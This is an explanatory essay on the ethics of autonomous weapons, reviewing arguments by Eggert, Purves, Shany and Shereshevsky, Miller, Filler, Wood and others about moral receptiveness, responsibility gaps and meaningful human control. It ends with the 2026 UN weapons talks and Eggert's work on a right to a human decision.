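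Engineers might instead program the weapon to act as though it had duties. Eggert compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In Mahi Hardalupas's version, the rulebook is for moral decisions. A weapon with such a rulebook might treat civilians exactly as if it knew they had rights. Eggert replies that fulfilling a duty means knowing one is under a moral constraint and deliberately obeying it.

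This seems right about duties, but people near the weapon may care much more about whether it spares them. A weapon with good enough rules could pass Eggert's 2022 test, which concerns only whom it would spare. The 2023 objection differs because it implies that something may be wrong with delegating the decision even if the weapon kills nobody who has a right to live.

### Moral receptiveness

The weapon lacks moral receptiveness, which in Eggert's account has at least three parts. Someone who has it can perceive the moral features of a situation, for example that a soldier is trying to surrender. They can also reason about those features, which includes weighing conflicting values and coping with situations they weren't trained for. Finally, they want to decide rightly, so the possibility of getting it wrong troubles them.

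Eggert thinks some decisions ought to be difficult. In *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save only one of her two children, and someone who found the choice easy would have missed something important about it. Eggert leaves open where moral receptiveness matters, though it plainly matters more in sentencing criminals than in sorting recycling. It probably matters most in decisions about what is just, and in those that sacrifice an innocent person's rights to prevent something worse. The decision to attack a military target is often of this kind when the attack will also kill civilians.

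The argument concerns narrow systems built for tasks such as identifying targets, and Eggert doubted that machines could learn some of the distinctions people draw in unfamiliar cases. Language models can now reason about moral dilemmas that are new to them, so reasoning ability separates humans from machines less clearly than it did in 2023. It is harder to establish whether a machine wants to decide rightly, because it could produce excellent moral arguments without caring about the outcome. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for building military robots that can draw moral distinctions and respond appropriately to blame, since they will sometimes make mistakes. A robot that improved after being blamed might want to do right, or might only have learned to avoid blame.

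Eggert claims that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. Members of a just society rely on each other's basic capacity to prefer justice to injustice. According to Eggert, this is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, and why parents should raise children capable of compassion. People who create artificial agents have a similar duty to make them responsible ones.

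The example of the psychopathic judge is less clear than it looks, because people would also expect him to pass bad sentences. Many people would still object to him if he passed exactly the sentences a good judge would, but a defendant might well prefer him to a compassionate judge who made more mistakes.

Some soldiers lack moral receptiveness too. Eggert answers that this shows only that some humans shouldn't make such decisions either. The answer is fair but incomplete. Armies can't reliably identify these soldiers, so a comparison of soldiers with machines has to include them.

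### Acting for the right reasons

Eggert builds on an argument from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They doubt that anyone can reduce moral judgement to rules a computer could follow, so they expect machines to make moral mistakes. They also argue that even a machine that never made such mistakes couldn't act for the right reasons, because it cannot treat anything as a reason. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, for whom the harm he does to others is no reason to hold back. They accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army, but see an important difference between expecting this and adopting a policy of sending large numbers to war.

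Purves and colleagues locate the problem in how the machine acts. Eggert adds that people who hand the decision to a machine fail in a duty to those the decision affects. This is an improvement because the people who deploy the machine certainly have duties, whereas complaining about a machine's motives is odd if it has none.

Purves and colleagues notice an awkward consequence of their argument. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it, but a mine that could recognise and spare civilians would be choosing whom to kill, and not for the right reasons. Their objection therefore applies to the mine that spares civilians but not to the ordinary one. They accept this, but regard the objection as only a pro tanto reason, which the protection of civilians might outweigh. They think it might also be outweighed if autonomous weapons were morally much better than human soldiers.

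Eggert also suggests that a lack of moral receptiveness is a pro tanto reason against delegating harmful decisions, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend. If it is fetishistic to accept 60 more wrongful deaths for the sake of accountability, it seems no better to accept them so that those who kill are morally receptive.

### The robot on the footbridge

Delegation also raises a problem about what makes harming wrong. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people. Most people think a bystander may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead, but may not push someone off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. A common explanation is that pushing him uses him as a means. Eggert suggests that such opportunistic harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal harm, partly because of what it reveals about the person who does it.

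If a robot on the bridge has no character for the push to reveal, part of what made pushing wrong is missing, and perhaps it is permissible for the robot to push. People could then make a forbidden act permissible by delegating it to a machine, which Eggert calls the Problem of Perverting Permissibility.

A similar problem arises with intentions. Most people see a moral difference between a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die, and a pilot who bombs civilians to demoralise the enemy. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, and nobody knows why it attacked, nobody can tell whether the deaths were a side effect of a justified attack or whether the weapon malfunctioned and hit the factory by accident.

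Eggert suggests basing the rules on victims' rights rather than on the agent's character or intentions, for instance by programming weapons never to kill civilians. Such a rule would be stricter than the laws of war and would forbid the attack on the factory if it would kill civilians. It would at least avoid the problem, since a person on a footbridge has the same claim not to be pushed no matter who pushes them.

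A simpler answer may be to look at the person who put the robot on the bridge. If she wanted it to push people off, she used them as means, just as if she had pushed them herself. If she had no idea what it would do, she risked other people's lives, and on Himmelreich's account she is answerable for that.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky object to autonomous weapons, even ones that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never require it. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't shoot, partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". The law allowed Orwell to kill him, and a machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have tried to kill him. An army of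 such machines might always use all the force the law allows.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their argument on choice more than on compassion, since soldiers can also be angry and cruel. They value a soldier's ability to hold his fire for any reason, even a whim, because it means that nobody's fate is settled in advance. They draw on Leveringhaus, who thinks preserving the freedom not to pull the trigger is essential to people's humanity in war, and they connect this freedom with human dignity.

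Whether a choice has this value probably depends on the reason for it. Engineers could program a weapon to hold its fire at random one time in twenty, but few people would think this made it more humane. Orwell's story is moving because he recognised a fellow human being. Much of modern warfare already lacks such moments. An artillery crew, for example, can refuse to fire, but it usually can't see what the people it targets are doing.

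The legal part of the argument is stronger and gives Eggert a better answer to the objection that the machine is only a weapon. A broad permission to kill is easier to tolerate if the people who have it often don't use it. If machines kill whenever it allows, the same permission will lead to more deaths, including wrongful ones, even if the officers who deploy the machines have good excuses. This is a reason to give machines a narrower permission than soldiers have.

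Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override their argument, particularly if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that the argument would be weaker if machines learned to imitate human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. An army could achieve some of this restraint without imitation by programming its weapons not to attack soldiers who are asleep, bathing or running for cover half-dressed.

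## What human control can do about responsibility, 2024 to 2026

A popular remedy for the responsibility gap is to keep a person in control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch recommended this in a 2016 memorandum to diplomats at the UN weapons talks, arguing that requiring "meaningful human control" would protect human dignity, help armies obey the law, close the accountability gap and "ensure that someone could be punished" for a weapon's unlawful acts.

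In *Rethinking ‘Meaningful Human Control’* (2024), a chapter in a book on military AI, Eggert asks what meaningful human control could achieve morally, taking it to mean direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions. She considers three problems that the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns raised in 2013: autonomous weapons may be unable to comply with the laws of war, their use may violate human dignity, and it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for the wrongs they do. She argues that human control does less to address each problem than its supporters assume.

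### Compliance and dignity

A person in control can stop a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians, or call off a strike that would kill too many of them. But the laws of war permit some wrongful killing, as Eggert argued in 2022, so a controller who enforced them perfectly would still allow wrongful deaths. Somebody has to work out which principles the controller should enforce before control can help.

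The dignity objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) doubts that this distinguishes them from other weapons, because a human decides to program the weapon to attack enemy combatants and the machine only picks which ones. He compares this to an artillery operator firing a mortar shell at enemy positions, which kills whoever happens to be where it lands. He also doubts that NATO's pilots in the Kosovo war, who flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, were thinking primarily about the value of human life.

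Eggert replies that human combatants can at least appreciate the value of life, whether or not they do, and that machines cannot. If other ways of killing also violate dignity, there is more than one kind of violation to worry about. But this doesn't show that human control would protect dignity. Soldiers commit atrocities, and a sadist may understand the value of a life and enjoy taking it. If autonomous weapons killed fewer innocent people, concern for dignity might even count in their favour.

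### Compensation, punishment and omissions

Human Rights Watch argues that if people are in control, others can hold them accountable when something goes wrong. Eggert replies, as in 2023, that compensation doesn't require this. Leveringhaus gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation, went on a shooting rampage and was later charged with murdering seventeen civilians. The United States compensated the people affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state can likewise pay compensation for the mistakes of a weapon it chose to launch.

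Eggert concludes that there is at least one fewer reason to care about human control. This is true for compensation, but Human Rights Watch also promised that someone could be punished, and the other grounds for compensation don't help with punishment.

Eggert suggests that human control matters for responsibility mainly because it turns harms caused by a weapon into harms that a person wrongly failed to prevent. A lifeguard who watches a child drown is responsible even though he didn't push her in. In the same way, someone who could and should have stopped a weapon is responsible for failing to do so, even if she didn't choose its target and couldn't have predicted it. This avoids Sparrow's objection that a commander's orders don't determine what the weapon does.

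The proposal requires an account of when the people in control ought to intervene, which Eggert doesn't provide. It also requires that they be able to intervene, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

### Ten seconds and half a second

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. It shows its operator a picture in which she can see children at the bus windows, and it will fire in ten seconds unless she presses a button.

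The operator has a duty to press the button, since supervising the drone is her job and the children have a right not to be killed. She knows enough to see that the strike is a mistake, and ten seconds is long enough to stop it. If she does nothing, there is no responsibility gap. A court could try her for letting the children die, though perhaps not for the same offence as a pilot who had deliberately bombed them.

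If the picture is blurred, it is less clear what she should have known. But she may still be at fault, because doubt about who is on the bus is a good reason to press the button. If she missed the children because she was looking at her phone, she was negligent.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) proposes judging operators partly by their attention. He thinks "meaningful" control is too vague and too passive, because an army could satisfy it with a kill-switch that nobody touches. He prefers "mindful" control, which requires the operator to be present, undistracted and deliberate. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the operator was attentive and whether she trusted the AI uncritically. The weapon's interface could also make her check other sources for signs of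 nearby civilians before she approves an attack.

Now suppose the drone fires after half a second. The operator might have time to press a button in response to a flash of light, but not to recognise the children, realise that the drone has made a mistake and decide to stop it. She couldn't prevent the deaths even if she were paying attention, so she has no duty to prevent them and is not to blame. Much the same would be true if she had ten seconds but forty drones to watch.

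An inquiry might blame the operator anyway, because she was sitting in front of a button that was supposed to stop the drone. Human control of this kind would make her a scapegoat. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns that operators may have no practical ability to intervene, while senior leaders escape responsibility by claiming they lacked knowledge or control.

So the responsibility gap returns, at least for the operator. But if the designers who settled on half a second could easily have allowed ten, they failed to prevent the deaths, and they had plenty of time to consider that decision. A weapon that protects a ship from missiles is different, because a ten-second delay might sink the ship. If such a weapon has been well tested and carefully deployed but shoots down a rescue helicopter, perhaps nobody is culpable. This is the gap in blame that Simpson and Müller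 described, and adding an operator with a button doesn't close it.

### Responsibility higher up

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is a moral responsibility gap but allows that there may be a legal one. If politicians and commanders deploy a weapon when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

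Miller gives the example of a warship under attack from more aircraft than its crew could target by hand, with no civilians present. The ship's weapon selects targets itself, but has a built-in delay so that an operator who receives new information can override it. If she fails to override it when she should, she is morally responsible, perhaps together with the commander. Miller's argument is very close to Eggert's proposal about omissions, and it depends on the delay being long enough for the operator to act.

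In the half-second case, Miller could still blame the people who deployed the weapon. That is convincing if they were reckless, but less so if they took a reasonable risk. He assumes that lethal weapons nobody can override are morally unacceptable even if they leave no responsibility gap, partly because they are inconsistent with meaningful human control.

Filler attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather than to the technology. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep. The navy removes captains who fail to build crews that can act responsibly without constant supervision. Filler argues that as people have less time to react, responsibility moves to those who design the rules of engagement, set the limits of an operation and authorise the weapon, and that a commander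 who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to use it.

Filler's principle that responsibility follows authority is a sensible way to run a navy, and it would stop senior officers from shifting blame to the operator. It ensures that someone can always be held accountable, but it doesn't show that this person is always culpable, since an officer can lose a command without being guilty of a crime.

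### Control before launch

The example of the operator may also put too much weight on the last moment before an attack. Merel Ekelhof argued in 2019 that people exercise control long before they activate a weapon. They set objectives, specify how to select targets, estimate the harm to civilians, judge whether it is proportionate and put limits on the operation. On this view, people can exercise control without a direct link to the weapon.

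Eggert accepts that people make decisions before activating a weapon, but replies that this doesn't show that control afterwards is unnecessary. Someone may program a weapon on Monday to attack enemy combatants, but on Tuesday the machine still selects the individual targets, and nobody may know why it attacked one person rather than another.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, gives the most detailed defence of control before launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. The people deploying it can keep it away from farms and building sites, send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be working, and program it to switch off after an hour. Wood thinks that if they understand the weapon and limit it in this way, it extends their will and remains under their control, even though they can't intervene after launch. It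 might still hit a bulldozer, but a soldier who throws a grenade into a building also risks killing civilians he can't see, and nobody says he has no control over the grenade.

Wood also argues that having a person approve each attack does not guarantee control. Some AI systems only recommend targets and leave the decision to a human. But a human who defers to the recommendations has handed over more of his judgement than an officer who carefully planned an autonomous attack. The operator with ten seconds could make the same mistake if she got used to trusting the drone.

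Wood's argument suggests that Eggert's proposal about omissions doesn't require real-time control. Suppose an officer forgets to exclude a building site from a weapon's search area, and the weapon destroys a bulldozer and kills the driver. The officer had a duty to exclude the site, knew or should have known about it, and had days to act. The death results from a human omission even though nobody could have stopped the weapon after launch.

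However, Wood's account excludes weapons that continue to learn in the field, and he suggests that armies probably shouldn't deploy them. These weapons most resemble the machines Matthias worried about in 2004. Control before launch also can't replace the kind of judgment Stanislav Petrov made in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch and he decided it was a false alarm. Eggert mentions Petrov when discussing Leveringhaus's argument that autonomous weapons make it impossible to revise a decision to kill.

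### Real-time control and a ban

If a person has to control each decision to kill in real time, the weapon isn't autonomous. Eggert therefore concludes that arguments for real-time control amount to arguments for banning autonomous weapons, and that people who accept them should aim for a ban instead of working out conditions for using the weapons. Real-time control would also reduce the speed that makes the weapons attractive.

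Taddeo and Blanchard hold that a weapon can operate independently and still be under human control, for instance through the political decision to deploy it and the choice of its tasks. Eggert replies that people worry about controlling these weapons because the weapons can act independently, whereas nobody worries about keeping control of kitchen knives. Defining autonomy as compatible with control doesn't remove that worry.

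Eggert doesn't reject human control, and argues for a ban only on the condition that protecting the values at stake requires a kind of control that is incompatible with autonomy. This leaves open whether protecting them does require such control, and Wood disputes that it does. He agrees that requiring real-time control would be a "ban in disguise", but concludes that control should be understood differently. He points out that the requirement would forbid anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. Eggert mentions missile defence in a note as the main exception to the opposition to autonomy, because speed is essential there.

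Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a UN review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without launching treaty negotiations, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Countries instead have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

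### A right to a human decision

Eggert's more recent work goes beyond weapons. She is pursuing a project called "The Ethics of Delegating to AI" as a fellow of AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme. In it, she asks what of moral significance people might lose by eliminating human decision-makers, and whether they have a right against algorithmic decisions in some contexts.

In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Eggert describes two ways to justify a right to a human decision. One appeals to consequences, such as accountability or people's ability to speak up for themselves. The other holds that, because of the kind of beings people are, another person with certain capacities should make certain decisions about them. The first would weaken if machines could secure the same benefits, but the second might not. Eggert also says that people may owe recompense to those whose rights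 they infringe, so working out what to do is only part of morality.

In 2025, Eggert won the American Philosophical Association's Frank Chapman Sharp Memorial Prize for an essay on defensive harming, the laws of war and autonomous weapons (*APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners*). The association awards the prize every two years for the best unpublished essay or monograph on the philosophy of war and peace. Eggert also won it in 2023, for "Duties to Rescue and Permissions to Harm".
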